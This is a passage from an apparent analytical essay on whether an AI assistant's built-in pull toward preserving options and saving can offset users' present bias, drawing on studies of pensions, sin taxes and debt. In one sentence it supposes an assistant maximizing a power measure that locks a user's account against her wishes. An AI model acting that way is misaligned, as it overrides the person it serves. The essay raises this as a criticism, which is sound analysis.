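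In a second example, the same pair of biases does harm. A four-week class requires three projects. Doing one project in a week takes 4 units of effort, doing two takes 10, and finishing the class is worth 17.5. Here b = 2 and λ = 3/4. A sophisticated student with only present bias knows that she would drop out if she had two projects left in the last week, so she does one in each of the last three weeks and gains 5.5. If she also has sunk-cost bias, she knows that she won't quit after the first project and would therefore leave the other two to the last week. Because she counts immediate effort double, the three projects seem to take 8 + 10 = 18 units when she considers starting the first. This is more than the reward, so she never takes the class and gains nothing.

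For naive students, the effect reverses. With present bias alone, such a student does one project, postpones the rest and drops out, losing 4. Adding sunk-cost bias makes her finish in the last week, gaining 3.5. Whether the second bias helps therefore depends on the task and on whether the person is aware of her biases.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that adding sunk-cost bias can improve or worsen a sophisticated person's outcome by almost (b − 1) times the effort required by the easiest route, which is almost that entire effort when b = 2. A naive person can do far worse, because every step she takes makes quitting look more painful. Kleinberg and colleagues construct projects with b = 2 and λ = 1/2 in which her total effort grows by about 11 percent with each added step, so a long enough project can take many times more effort than it is worth.

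These results make it hard to defend the assistant's bias toward accumulation by pointing to its effect on saving. Sunk-cost bias is a single, stable tendency, yet it offsets present bias at the gym and compounds it in the class. There is no reason to expect the assistant's bias to offset present bias more consistently.

### Measuring what she would really do

The best reply is that the assistant needn't count options that its user would never manage to use. Heitzig and Potham's measure of power accounts for how a person would act if she had a given goal. They don't apply it to temptation, but their formula suggests that the measure can favour removing a temptation if the assistant's prediction of her behaviour includes her present bias.

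Suppose the bonus could pay for a holiday now or for any one of three things next year. If the money stays within reach, she can certainly have the holiday, but she has only a 40 percent chance of leaving the money alone long enough to get whichever later thing she wants. With ζ = 2, and ignoring the discount for delay, her power is log₂(1 + 3 × 0.4²) = 0.57 bits. If she locks the money away for a year, she can't have the holiday, but she is certain to get whichever later thing she chooses. Her power is then log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, so the assistant recommends the lock.

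If a user has better self-control, with a 90 percent chance of leaving the money alone, her power is 1.78 bits without the lock and 1.58 with it, so the assistant leaves the account open instead. By this measure, the deadline would also be better for the student on the three-week course, since she passes with it and drops out without it. An assistant built this way would no longer reinforce present bias by opposing decisions simply because they close off options.

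The reply is good, but it weakens the second-best argument in another way. The assistant needs an estimate of the user's present bias to predict what she would do, so any cancellation is deliberate, as it is when a designer tunes the assistant's bias toward accumulation to β.

The result also depends on the designer's list of goals. With one later goal instead of three, leaving the account open scores higher even when the user has only a 40 percent chance of reaching that goal. A lower γₕ has a similar effect, because it makes next year's goals count for less. The setting that best restrains the assistant's bias toward accumulation would therefore also make it less willing to help her resist temptation. The calculation also leaves out whether she asked for the lock, so an assistant that maximized this measure might close the account of a user who wanted the holiday and had good reason to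 take it.

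## One pull for people who differ

Even in decisions where the pull opposes present bias, a strength that suits one user can harm another. An average β of 0.95 could mean that almost everyone has a slight present bias, or that a few people have a strong one and most have none. A weak pull would help nearly everyone in the first population, but in the second it would do too little for the few with a strong bias and distort the choices of the rest.

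### How β varies

Stango and Zinman, in *Behavioral Biases Are Temporally Stable*, asked 1,422 American adults to divide 100 hypothetical tokens between a sooner and a later date, 24 times each. They counted someone as present-biased if she put more tokens on the sooner date when that date was today than when it was five weeks away, and as future-biased if she put fewer. They also asked people to choose between a delicious snack and a healthier one, once for now and once for five weeks later. A present-biased person chooses the delicious snack for now but the healthier one for later.

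They compare their results with those of Andreoni and Sprenger, Barcellos and Carvalho, Carvalho and colleagues, and Bradford and colleagues.

| Study | Choice | Present-biased | Future-biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stango and Zinman | Money | 26% | 36% |
| Barcellos and Carvalho | Money | 29% | 37% |
| Carvalho and colleagues (Iceland) | Money | 28% | 31% |
| Andreoni and Sprenger | Money | 14% | 12% |
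| Bradford and colleagues | Money | over 50% | 26% |
| Stango and Zinman | Snacks | 15% | 7% |
| Barcellos and Carvalho | Snacks | 6% | 9% |

Most of the shifts in the token task were small. If we count only shifts of more than 20 tokens, 3 percent of Stango and Zinman's participants were present-biased and 5 percent future-biased. In the earlier token example, a shift that large would require a β of about 0.66. Some small shifts are probably mistakes, since 41 percent of participants put more tokens on the sooner date at least once after the reward for waiting had gone up. The snack questions are closer to real consumption but cruder, because someone who chooses the healthy snack both times may still have a present bias too weak to change her answer.

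Testing the same people again helps separate lasting differences from mistakes. Meier and Sprenger did this in *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences*, using a free tax-filing centre in Boston for people on low and moderate incomes. In 2007 and 2008, clients chose between $50 later and smaller amounts sooner, and one in ten received what they had chosen. The average answers hardly changed. Among the 203 people who took part both times and answered consistently within each list of choices, the correlation between the two years' choices was about 0.5, and 40 percent had a β within 0.05 of the previous year's figure. Changes in income, employment or family did not predict whose answers would change. Stango and Zinman retested their panel after three years and also found moderate stability, and their estimate rose sharply when they allowed for measurement error. So people seem to differ in lasting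 ways, though a single test is only a rough guide to any one person.

A designer can't easily tell from other characteristics who needs the pull. *We are all Behavioral, More or Less* (Stango and Zinman, 2020) measured 17 biases in 845 members of the same panel, and the median person had 10 of them. The average correlation between two biases was only 0.13, rising to 0.25 between closely related ones. The two measures of present bias, for money and for snacks, correlated more with ordinary impatience than with other biases. People with stronger cognitive skills had somewhat fewer biases (the average correlation was −0.25), but education was a poor predictor. Biases varied more among the most educated people than between the most and least educated.

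### People who indulge too little

Economists who study how to correct present bias usually leave out people with β above 1. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2005), in *Optimal taxes for sin goods*, mention such people in a footnote and then assume there are none, because present bias seems more common. Rizzo and Whitman complain that this is typical. They cite Ran Kivetz and Anat Keinan, who concluded in 2006 that "consumers sometimes suffer from excessive farsightedness" and come to regret it. In earlier work, Kivetz and Itamar Simonson described people who choose a luxury prize over cash of equal or greater value because they expect to spend the cash on necessities. The luxury is a commitment device that makes them indulge. An assistant that counts options would advise them to take the cash.

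Any pull toward saving harms a user like this. In the two-period model, a user with $30,000 and β = 1.2 already saves too much, which costs her the equivalent of $124. A pull of 1.2 raises the weight she gives to the later period from 1.2 to 1.44. This doubles her bias on a logarithmic scale and roughly quadruples the cost, to $492.

It isn't clear how many such people there are. Stango and Zinman consider future bias poorly understood, and a small shift toward the future in how someone divides hypothetical tokens is weak evidence that they will regret saving. But a small shift toward the present is also weak evidence that someone will regret spending, so a designer can't justify dismissing only one group as noise.

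### Two kinds of user

In an illustrative population, every user has $30,000 to divide between two periods. Half of them have β = 1 and half have β = 0.7. The table gives the equivalent losses by the long-run standard, calculated with the loss formula for the two-period model.

| Pull factor k | Loss with β = 1 | Loss with β = 0.7 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no pull) | $0 | $471 | $235 |
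| 1.05 | $9 | $352 | $180 |
| 1.1 | $34 | $254 | $144 |
| 1.2 | $124 | $114 | $119 |
| 1.43 | $471 | $0 | $235 |

A single pull of about 1.2 minimizes the average loss. It cuts that loss roughly in half, but unbiased users, who lost nothing without the pull, now lose slightly more than biased users. A pull of 1.43 corrects the biased users completely, but the average loss is exactly the same as with no pull, and unbiased users now bear all of it.

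A pull of 1.1 achieves more than three quarters of the reduction that a pull of 1.2 does, at little more than a quarter of the cost to unbiased users. Raising the pull from 1.1 to 1.2 costs each unbiased user another $90 and saves each biased user $141.

### A general rule for small biases

The halving in this example follows from how much people differ, and a simple rule gives the answer for other populations. Write b for −ln β, so that b = 0 means no present bias and b is negative for someone with future bias. Write a for ln k. The pull cancels the bias when a = b, and for small biases the loss, as a share of the user's wealth, is close to (a − b)²/8. If everyone has the same wealth and the same pull, the average loss is therefore proportional to

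mean of (a − b)² = a² − 2a(mean b) + mean of b²

This is smallest when a equals the mean of b. The most that a common pull can remove, as a share of the original loss, is then

(mean b)² / (mean of b²)

A common pull does harm on average once a is more than twice the mean of b. In the example, the mean of b is 0.178, so the best k is 1.195 and the pull stops helping on average when k reaches 1.43.

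When everyone has either no bias or the same present bias, the share of the loss that a common pull can remove is at most the proportion of people who have the bias. If only a tenth of users are present-biased, that is a tenth of the loss. People with future bias lower the figure further. In Stango and Zinman's snack task, 15 percent of people were biased toward the present and 7 percent toward the future. If their biases were all equal in size, a common pull could remove only 0.08²/0.22, or 3 percent, of the loss. Mistakes in the answers exaggerate the differences between people, but even if half the measured variation were error, the figure would rise only to about 6 percent. In most of the money studies, future bias is more common than present bias, so if biases were again equal in size, any pull toward saving would do harm on average.

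A common pull works much better under other assumptions. If b averages 0.29 (a β of about 0.75) and its standard deviation is half of that, a common pull can remove 80 percent of the loss. The result depends on how much b varies relative to its average, and the snack answers are too coarse to measure this.

Other biases that affect saving also change how much of the loss a common pull can remove. Suppose the standard deviation of b equals its mean, so that a common pull can remove half the loss. If everyone also has a second, equally variable bias toward spending that adds to the first, and the two are unrelated, the pull can remove 67 percent of the loss because few people are extreme in both. With the 0.25 correlation that Stango and Zinman found between related biases, it can remove 62 percent. But if the second bias is toward saving too much and is equally large on average, the mean of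 the combined bias is zero and a common pull can't help.

The pull itself may also vary, between people or between decisions. Suppose that a = sp, where p is the relative strength of the pull in each case and s is an overall strength that the designer sets. The largest share of the loss she can remove is then

[mean of pb]² / [(mean of p²)(mean of b²)]

This is the squared "uncentred" correlation between pull and bias, calculated without subtracting the averages first. In the population with two kinds of user, a pull (measured by a) that is twice as strong for the biased half as for the other half can remove 80 percent of the loss. If it is twice as strong for the unbiased half, it can remove only 20 percent, much less than a common pull can.

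The worse case, in which the pull mainly affects people who don't need it, could easily arise. Rizzo and Whitman note that moderate drinkers respond more to price changes than heavy drinkers do. Users with a strong present bias may likewise overrule their assistants more often.

The formula also covers decisions in which the pull and present bias act in the same direction, if we count p as negative in those decisions. Suppose every user has the same β, but the pull offsets present bias in only three quarters of equally important decisions and adds to it in the rest. The pull can then remove at most 25 percent of the loss.

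### Taxes that correct only on average

Economists face the same problem when a tax has to correct many different harms at one rate. An ideal tax would exactly match the damage each product does, but lawmakers can often base the tax only on some feature of the product. In *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies*, Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues (2018) prove that under certain conditions the efficiency loss is proportional to the sum of the squared errors in the tax. The best tax is then the regression line that predicts damage from the feature, and its R² is the share of the ideal tax's gain that it achieves. The main conditions are that each product's damage is fixed, that demand responds linearly to price, and that the errors are unrelated to how strongly buyers respond to the price or switch between products.

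One of their applications is fuel economy. American standards act like a tax on a car's fuel use per mile, but total emissions also depend on how many miles the car lasts, which varies a great deal between models. The R² is 0.29, so the policy achieves less than a third of what a tax on lifetime emissions would. By contrast, a policy based on older, noisier laboratory tests of fuel economy achieves more than 95 percent of the ideal gain. Whether a crude correction is good enough therefore has to be measured case by case.

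Their R² is a less strict test than the uncentred correlation. They measure the gain from a starting point where every product is already taxed at the average rate, and their regression fits both a base rate and a slope. The designer in the rule above starts from no pull and can only scale the whole pull up or down. In the population with two kinds of user, R² would be 1 whichever half had the stronger pull, because a line always fits two points exactly, but the uncentred correlation distinguishes the good match, at 80 percent, from the bad one, at 20 percent.

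O'Donoghue and Rabin study taxes on goods such as potato chips, when only some buyers have a present bias. A person should buy a bag if her enjoyment is greater than c + p, where c is the later cost to her health and p is the price. She actually buys it if her enjoyment is greater than β(c + p + t), where t is the tax. If every buyer had the same β, the right tax would raise c + p by a factor of 1/β, exactly like the ideal pull. If a share φ of buyers has that β and the rest have no bias, and if all levels of enjoyment are equally common, the best tax is

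t = φβ(1 − β)(c + p) / (1 − φ + φβ²)

When the health cost is twice the price and half the buyers have β = 0.9, this comes to 14.9 percent of the price. When only a fifth do, it is 5.6 percent. If half the buyers have β = 0.7, the formula implies that the best tax removes 33 percent of the loss. This is less than the 50 percent in the savings example because present-biased buyers discount the tax along with the other later costs.

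The average bias is only an approximate guide to the best tax. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's numerical example, the best tax when half the buyers have β = 0.95 is slightly less than half of what it would be if all of them did. Under its own assumptions, *The Political Economy of Sin Taxes* (2009) instead reports a best tax that exceeds the average distortion.

O'Donoghue and Rabin mainly argue that a small tax does much more good than harm. An unbiased buyer gives up only chips that were barely worth it to her, while a biased buyer gives up chips she would be much better off without. Similarly, a pull of k = 1.05 costs an unbiased user $9 and saves a biased one $119. In their model some positive tax is best for any mixture of tastes and self-control problems, so a lawmaker could introduce a small one without knowing the whole distribution of β.

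That conclusion assumes that nobody has β above 1. When some people are future-biased, a small pull helps on average only if the mean of b is positive. Checking this requires knowing much less than the full distribution, but even the sign of the mean is uncertain in the studies above. It seems to depend on whether people are choosing snacks or money, and on who ran the study.

### Poorer users

The pull may also differ between rich and poor users. In the count of apples and buns, spending a coin costs a poorer shopper more bits, which suggests that she would feel a stronger pull. But the coin also matters more to her own later enjoyment, so we need to compare the two effects. Suppose the assistant gives a weight of θ to the natural logarithm of the number of combinations. If the user keeps n coins for later, this adds about

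θ[n/(n + 1) + n/(n + 2)]

to the weight she already gives to the later period. With θ = 0.15, the extra weight is 0.30 for a user who keeps a hundred coins, 0.26 for one who keeps ten and 0.18 for one who keeps two. By this measure the pull is roughly equal for most users and weaker for the very poor.

Heitzig and Potham's way of adding up power over time reverses this, because it heavily penalizes periods of low power. If we again measure a user's power by the count of apples and buns, with η = 1, a user with a tenth as many coins faces a pull about a hundred times as strong (as long as both users have plenty of coins). Any setting that noticeably affected the richer user would leave the poorer one almost unable to spend.

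A stronger pull on poorer users would be useful if they had a stronger present bias, but the evidence for this is thin. Stango and Zinman found that demographic characteristics explain little about who has which biases. Meier and Sprenger cite evidence that poor households discount the future much more steeply than wealthy ones, but that is ordinary impatience, which the long-run standard does not try to correct. β is also harder to measure for someone with no savings, who may take $20 today instead of waiting for more because she has a bill to pay. Present bias could still be more common among the poor, since people who overspend tend to end up with less money.

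If wealth and present bias are unrelated, a pull that varies with wealth makes matters worse. Suppose half the users in each wealth group have β = 0.7, and the pull is a hundred times as strong for the poorer group. A designer who sets it correctly for poorer users leaves richer ones with almost none. She can then remove at most half of the loss among poorer users, who are half the population, or about a quarter of the loss overall. Antonelli, Castaldo and colleagues bring the main models of sin taxes into one framework and also stress that policy conclusions depend on how tastes, self-control problems and poverty interact.

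### Whether the average justifies the harm

In the illustration, a pull of 1.2 costs each unbiased user $124 and saves each biased user $357. If we give everyone's losses equal weight, as O'Donoghue and Rabin do, this is a clear improvement. Rizzo and Whitman object that adding up losses this way requires us to compare one person's satisfaction with another's. The comparison is easier here than in most cases because the users, unlike real ones, have equal wealth and enjoy money equally.

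One advantage of a tax over the pull is that the government can return the revenue. Suppose that after a tax of 10 cents a bag, the present-biased half of buyers each buy six bags a month and the unbiased half each buy four. If everyone gets back an equal share of the revenue, an unbiased buyer pays 40 cents and receives 50. The extra 10 cents may more than make up for the few bags she gives up. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that, in their model, some tax can make both groups better off on average if β is greater than 1 − φ, or 0.5 when half the buyers are biased. An assistant's pull raises no revenue, so the unbiased user gets nothing in return for her $124.

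Many people also think it is worse to harm someone than to fail to help someone else. They should want a weaker pull, but they needn't reject it. If we count each dollar an unbiased user loses as two, the best pull in the illustration falls from about 1.2 to 1.13. An unbiased user then loses about $53, and a biased one still gains about $260. The best pull gets closer to 1 as we give the harm more weight.

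The case for the pull is stronger if the same people are sometimes biased and sometimes not. O'Donoghue and Rabin make a similar point about tastes that change from day to day, which turn an average gain into a gain for each person. If every user had β = 0.7 in half of her decisions and β = 1 in the other half, a pull of 1.2 would reduce each user's average loss from $235 to $119, and no user would lose for another's benefit. Meier and Sprenger's results are consistent with some such variation, since many people's measured β changed within a year, though part of the change is surely error. But to the extent that differences between people last, someone with β = 1 gets no later benefit to make up for the harm, and someone with β above 1 loses even more each time.

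## How the balance changes over time

An assistant's bias toward accumulation may offset a user's present bias this year but not in five years. She may find ways around it or learn to restrain herself without help. She will also get older, and developers will update her assistant. No study seems to have followed users of an option-preserving assistant for years. The closest real case is automatic enrolment in pensions, in which an employer pays part of each worker's wages into a retirement account unless she opts out. It pushes all workers toward accumulation, whatever their β.

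### Pensions that workers join by default

The most encouraging results come from Denmark. In *Active vs. Passive Decisions and Crowdout in Retirement Savings Accounts*, Chetty, Friedman and colleagues (2012) used tax records for the whole population, with 41 million observations on savings, to follow people who moved to employers that paid more into their retirement accounts. For each extra krone the new employer contributed, a worker's total saving across all her accounts rose by about 0.8 kroner, even when she could have undone the whole increase by cutting her own contributions. The effect lasted at least ten years and was just as large for people who had moved because of a mass layoff, so keen savers seeking out generous employers can't explain it.

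Denmark also made everyone put 1 percent of earnings into a retirement account from 1998 until 2003. Total saving rose by nearly that much, even among people who were already saving more than 1 percent voluntarily. Chetty and colleagues estimate that at least 85 percent of people are passive, meaning that they leave their own contributions and other savings alone when an automatic contribution rises, and spend less because less money reaches their bank accounts. When the scheme ended, total saving fell sharply, which suggests that people had not formed a lasting habit in those six years.

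American results are much weaker. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic increases in workers' contributions, or both. They compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Extrapolating from the first year of employment, much as early studies did, they estimated an average gain in saving of 2.6 percent of income. The estimate fell to 0.6 percent when they followed workers for longer and subtracted what workers lost or withdrew on leaving the firm.

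Part of the gap closed because workers who had not been automatically enrolled raised their contributions on their own. Many workers also refused the automatic increases. In a larger sample of 21 pension plans, 43 percent accepted the first increase, 36 percent the second and 29 percent the third. Others left their jobs before they were entitled to keep all of their employer's contributions, and departing workers took 42 percent of their balances in cash. Nine firms is a small sample, and acceptance was higher, at 60 to 63 percent, in plans run by the investment company Vanguard. But even with Vanguard's rates, the estimate for firms that introduced both policies rises only from 0.8 to 1.1 percent of income.

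Withdrawals probably explain some of the difference between the two countries, since Danish savers generally can't reach their retirement accounts before they retire. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Present Bias Causes and Then Dissipates Auto-Enrollment Savings Effects*, model how a single bias could produce both the early gain and the later loss. A naive worker keeps putting off the small effort of choosing a savings rate. Without automatic enrolment she therefore saves nothing, and with it she saves at the default rate. When she changes jobs, her savings move to an account that she can draw on if she pays a penalty, and her present bias now tempts her to spend them. She will have spent everything from all but her last job before she retires if

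β ≤ [(1 − p)/(1 + mM)] × (retirement income from other sources / pay)

Here p is the penalty, m is the share of pay on which the employer matches her contributions, and M is the matching rate. With a penalty of 10 percent, a match of 50 percent on the first 6 percent of pay, and other retirement income equal to two thirds of pay, the threshold is 0.58. She spends at least part of the savings if β is below about 0.75. A worker with no present bias picks her own contribution rate at once, so the default makes no difference to her.

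An experiment in Afghanistan supports the first half of this account. In *Mobilizing Savings with Automatic Contributions*, Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani randomly assigned 967 employees of one firm to a default contribution of 0 or 5 percent. Default enrolment increased saving rates by 40 percentage points, an effect they attribute mainly to present bias. If the second half is also right, it is a problem for the second-best argument, because the people for whom the case for an offset is strongest, those with a β between 0.5 and 0.7, are also the most likely to spend what it has saved for them.

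### Debt and fees in other accounts

A worker can also undo a push toward saving by borrowing. The British government randomly assigned small firms their start dates for automatic enrolment, which allowed an unusually good test of this. Beshears, Blakstad and colleagues (2024) linked pension records to credit files for employees of about 160,000 such firms in *Does Pension Automatic Enrollment Increase Debt?* Each month of enrolment added £33 to £39 to the average worker's pension savings and £7 to her unsecured debt, such as personal loans and overdrafts. The added debt was about a fifth of the added savings, and about half of what workers themselves paid in.

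This borrowing may have made sense, because workers who opted out would have lost their employers' contributions, which were larger than their own. Mortgages rose too, by £120 a month on average, partly because more people had one. Loan defaults fell and credit scores rose slightly. But higher minimum contributions may have led to worse results. Beshears and colleagues report Choukhmane and Palmer's finding that when Britain raised the minimum from 2 percent to 5 percent and then 8 percent, people cut their spending by only 34 pence for every £1 of lost take-home pay and added 79 pence to their credit card balances.

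Other studies found less borrowing. *Borrowing to Save?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2022) found that automatic enrolment raised the total contributions of the US Army's civilian employees by 4.1 percent of annual salary after four years, with no significant change in debt excluding car loans and first mortgages. But the sample was too small to rule out extra debt of up to 28 percent of the extra contributions. *Do Savings Nudges Cause Borrowing?* (Medina and Pagel, 2022) studied 3.1 million customers of a Mexican bank, most of whom received messages for seven weeks encouraging them to save. The cardholders whom an algorithm predicted would respond most increased their savings by 6.1 percent, and did so by spending less rather than borrowing more. But those who already had card debt did not use the new savings to pay it off, although the bank's cards charged 35 percent interest on average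 and its checking accounts paid none. Someone who keeps an extra $1,000 in checking instead of paying off that debt loses about $350 a year.

Help with paying one bill can also lead to fees elsewhere. *Side Effects of Nudging* (Medina, 2021) reports a trial of credit card payment reminders with 26,069 users of a money-management platform in Brazil, all of whom had paid a late fee before. The reminders reduced late fees by 14 percent but raised overdraft fees by 9 percent. Users who had overdrawn their accounts in the past paid 5 percent more in total, while the rest saved 15 percent. According to the trial's registration, *Selective Attention in Consumer Finance* (Medina, 2018), 31 percent of those who avoided a late payment incurred overdraft fees instead.

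### What an assistant could and could not prevent

An assistant that sees all of a user's accounts should avoid the Brazilian problem, because it can check whether paying the card will overdraw the checking account. *Using AI and Behavioral Finance to Cope with Limited Attention* (Ben-David, Mintz and Sade, 2019) found that reminders sent only when needed helped stop users of a similar platform from overdrawing. An option-preserving assistant would also resist cashing out a pension after a job change to spend the money. It would probably suggest repaying card debt from idle savings too, since interest reduces what the user can buy later.

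That last suggestion could backfire. Medina and Pagel discuss a theory that people keep savings and debts apart to restrain themselves, because a card with a zero balance tempts them to use it again. If the theory is right, repaying the debt frees up credit for the user to spend, and the assistant has to resist those purchases too.

In Beshears and colleagues' model, a pension default works because changing it takes some effort, however little, but a user can overrule her assistant in one sentence. If the assistant also fills in forms for her, defaults elsewhere will become somewhat less effective too. Most Danes saved more because the money never reached their bank accounts. The assistant's user can see the money and is asking to spend it, so she is more like the American workers who faced automatic contribution increases, most of whom did not accept them.

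She can also spend through an account the assistant doesn't manage, or change assistants. In Vanguard's automatic plans, 52 percent of new employees have left their employer within three years, and replacing an assistant is presumably easier than replacing a job. For the user with $30,000 and β = 0.7, a pull of 1.43 is exactly right. If the pull (measured by ln k) shrinks in the same proportion as the American pension effect did as she finds ways around it, it falls to 1.09, and her loss rises from zero to about $280. That is less than the $471 she would lose without any pull, but an engineer who looked only at the first year would think the problem was solved.

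It matters who offsets the assistant's bias. Chetty and colleagues found that people who were wealthier, older or trained in economics were more likely to offset automatic contributions. If such people have little present bias, offsetting the assistant's bias does them no harm and may do them good. But in the model of workers who spend their pensions between jobs, the people with the strongest present bias undo the most saving. If the same happened with an assistant, it would mainly influence people who don't need it. It isn't clear which pattern an assistant would produce.

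### When the user learns to restrain herself

If a user already restrains herself, like the one with a budget described earlier, the assistant's pull corrects her a second time. Automatic enrolment seems to do little harm of this kind. Beshears and colleagues say that it would have little effect at any stage on a worker who fully foresees her own present bias, presumably because she sets her own savings rate without delay. The assistant's pull, by contrast, applies to any spending the user still proposes.

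Other users learn restraint later. In the following illustration, k stays at 1.43 while a user with $30,000 gradually brings her spending under control. Her "effective β" is the β that would explain how she divides her money without the assistant.

| Effective β | Loss without the pull | Loss with k = 1.43 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | $471 | $0 |
| 0.8 | $186 | $67 |
| 0.9 | $42 | $235 |
| 1 | $0 | $471 |

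The pull starts to harm her when her effective β passes about 0.84, which happens after she has corrected only about half of her bias. She may not notice, because the assistant seems the same to her.

Learning can also have the opposite effect if she stops making an effort because the assistant seems to be taking care of things. *Semblance of Success in Nudging Consumers* (Guttman-Kenney, Adams and colleagues, 2024) describes an intervention that hid the option of automatically paying only the minimum on a credit card. Cardholders signed up for larger automatic payments but then made fewer payments by hand, and their debt did not fall. Beshears and colleagues also cite evidence that workers enrolled automatically by one employer save less at the next one if it leaves enrolment to them.

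A user who drops her budget in this way avoids the double correction, since the assistant's pull replaces her own restraint instead of adding to it. But she gains nothing she didn't already have. If she later loses access to the assistant, or an engineer removes the pull, she will be worse off than if she had never used it, at least until she starts budgeting again.

### The last period

Present bias can distort a choice only if there is a later date to neglect. As an illustration, suppose that a user has reached the last period of her life with wealth W, and has nobody to leave it to. Whatever her β, she wants to spend it all, which is right by the long-run standard. Her assistant adds a weight of λ on the logarithm of what is left, so it maximizes

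ln c + λ ln(W − c)

and spends W/(1 + λ). With λ = 0.3, it keeps 0.3/1.3, or 23 percent, of her wealth unspent. If she has $30,000, that is about $6,900 she will never use. One period earlier, the same weight exactly cancelled a β of 0.7. (A pull that multiplied her own weight on later spending would cause no such problem, because in the last period there is nothing to multiply.)

The mismatch begins long before the end. Suppose she has n periods still to come, with no interest and δ = 1. Her spending in each of them will be some fraction of what she leaves now, so with logarithmic enjoyment her later happiness rises with n ln(W − c). On the day, she multiplies this by β, and with the assistant she spends W/(1 + βn + λ). She should spend W/(1 + n). The two are equal when

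λ = (1 − β)n

The weight that cancels her bias therefore shrinks as she has less time left. The table shows the share of her wealth she spends in the current period if β = 0.7.

| Periods still to come | Best share | Share without the pull | Share with λ = 0.3 | λ that would cancel the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.8% | 6.7% | 6.5% | 6 |
| 5 | 16.7% | 22.2% | 20.8% | 1.5 |
| 1 | 50% | 58.8% | 50% | 0.3 |
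| 0 | 100% | 100% | 76.9% | 0 |

A fixed weight of 0.3 barely helps her when she is young, is the right size at only one point, and then holds back her spending at the end. If a designer chose a weight of 6 to suit her with 20 periods left and never changed it, the assistant would leave 86 percent of her money unspent in the last period.

In this model, an assistant could also have the right λ in every period. If it adds up her options over her n remaining periods, with a weight of 0.3 on each, then λ = 0.3n, which matches the last column in every row. So the objection that she never gets to spend depends on how far ahead the assistant looks. An assistant that always looks 20 periods ahead keeps λ at 6, even when she has two periods left. To get λ right throughout, the assistant needs an estimate of how long she will live and a weight that happens to equal 1 − β.

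### Retirees who spend slowly

Old age may be the worst time for an extra push toward saving, because many retirees already spend their savings more slowly than the simplest life-cycle models predict. Some die with a large share intact. If retirees are overcautious, the push would make an existing mistake worse, but there are also good reasons to hold money back.

One reason to keep savings in reserve is not knowing how long they have to last. With an uncertain lifespan, n in the model becomes the expected number of periods to come. A woman who expects ten more years should spend one eleventh of her savings this year. If she dies before next year, she leaves ten elevenths unspent, although she planned perfectly. Large medical bills are another reason, especially where a long nursing home stay could use up everything she owns. An assistant would be right to urge her to keep a reserve, though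 she may already have one for the same reason.

Many people also want to leave money to their children. Present bias can therefore make them leave too little even in the last period, because the children will enjoy the money later. Suppose a mother gives a weight of 0.3 to the logarithm of what she leaves them. By the long-run standard she should leave 23 percent of her wealth, but with β = 0.7 she leaves only 17 percent. An assistant with λ = 0.3 raises this to 34 percent, which is further from the standard than she would have been without it. An observer who saw an old woman leave 23 percent of her wealth could not tell from that alone whether she was a mother with no present bias or a childless user whose assistant had restrained her spending.

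Slow spending is also some evidence that retirees with savings don't have a strong present bias, which would leave little for an assistant's bias toward accumulation to offset. This evidence is weak, because people who overspent earlier in life have little left to spend slowly. A retiree who still runs up card debt each month could benefit from the assistant's bias at 75 as much as she did at 40, as long as the assistant allows for the years she has left.

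### When the assistant changes and the user does not

The balance can also shift without any change in the user. Meier and Sprenger, and later Stango and Zinman, found that measures of present bias are moderately stable over one to three years. An assistant's bias toward accumulation could change overnight when its developer releases an update.

In the earlier illustration, the assistant counts combinations of goods, and its λ of 0.3 exactly offsets a β of 0.7 when there are two goods. If an update lets it order a third, λ rises to 0.45 and a user with $30,000 loses about $73. The loss grows to $256 with a fourth good and $510 with a fifth, which is more than the $471 she would lose from her present bias alone. This can happen even if she never wants any of the new goods and the engineers added them only for convenience.

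A longer planning horizon has a similar effect. If the assistant with a weight of 0.3 on each future period starts looking 40 periods ahead instead of 20, λ doubles from 6 to 12. A user with β = 0.7 and 20 periods to come then spends 3.7 percent of her wealth in the current period, when 4.8 percent would be best. With five periods to come, she spends 6.1 percent, when 16.7 percent would be best.

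An assistant could also become more persuasive. If the program has k = 2 but the user resists half of it (again measured by ln k), the effective pull is 1.41, and with β = 0.7 she loses almost nothing. If a later version is more persuasive and she resists only a tenth, the effective pull rises to 1.87 and she loses about $266, even though the program's k is still 2.

Some improvements would weaken the pull instead. An assistant that learned which goods she wants could stop counting the others. In the example with five goods, this might bring λ back to 0.3, but it might equally bring λ down to 0.15 if she wanted only one of them, and then half of her present bias would return.

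## Whether to keep the pull, tune it or correct the bias directly

If one update can double an assistant's pull toward accumulation, another can presumably remove it. So the premise that nobody can simply remove either distortion seems to hold only for present bias, since nobody knows how to raise a person's β to 1 and keep it there.

The theorem needs only one fixed distortion, though. The designer can set the assistant's k, like the regulated price in Lancaster's example. If β is fixed at 0.7 and the pull is the only thing the designer can change, the best k is 1.43, not 1. So the theorem can justify having a pull, but not whatever pull an assistant happens to have. Leaving k at 2 is also a choice, and the designer should be able to defend it.

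### What might stop a designer from removing it

One possible constraint is ignorance of the user's goals, which engineers can't fix by editing the program. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell argues that people's values drift, so errors in a model of those values grow over time. He says an AI that properly allowed for this would face such a wide range of possible future values that serving them would amount to maximizing the person's power.

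He is partly right, and to that extent the preference for open options isn't a distortion. Suppose a user can either book a holiday now that is worth 10 to her, or keep the money and choose next year between two other trips. Each trip is equally likely to be worth 12 or 6. If she had to pick one today, it would be worth 9 on average. But next year she will know which is better, and there is a three in four chance that at least one will be worth 12, so keeping the money is worth 10.5. She should keep it even by the long-run standard. An engineer who removed every preference for open options would remove this benefit too. The preference is a distortion only to the extent that the assistant values options at more than this, for instance by counting goods she will never want.

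However, ignorance of her goals doesn't determine how strong the pull should be. Du and colleagues' copilot had the same information about the landing site at every bonus weight. The constraint explains why an assistant might have some pull, but not why k should be 2 instead of 1.1.

Another possible constraint is cost. A pull might emerge from training without anyone intending it, and training it out might make the assistant worse at other tasks. But a developer could overcome this constraint by spending enough. In the earlier population, where half the users have β = 0.7 and half have no bias, the best common pull still leaves an average loss of $119 per user. A developer with a million such users would be justified in spending up to $119 million to correct both errors fully. The developer pays for the training, though, while the users bear the loss, so the developer may describe the pull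 as impossible to remove when it is only expensive.

### Matching the user's discount rate

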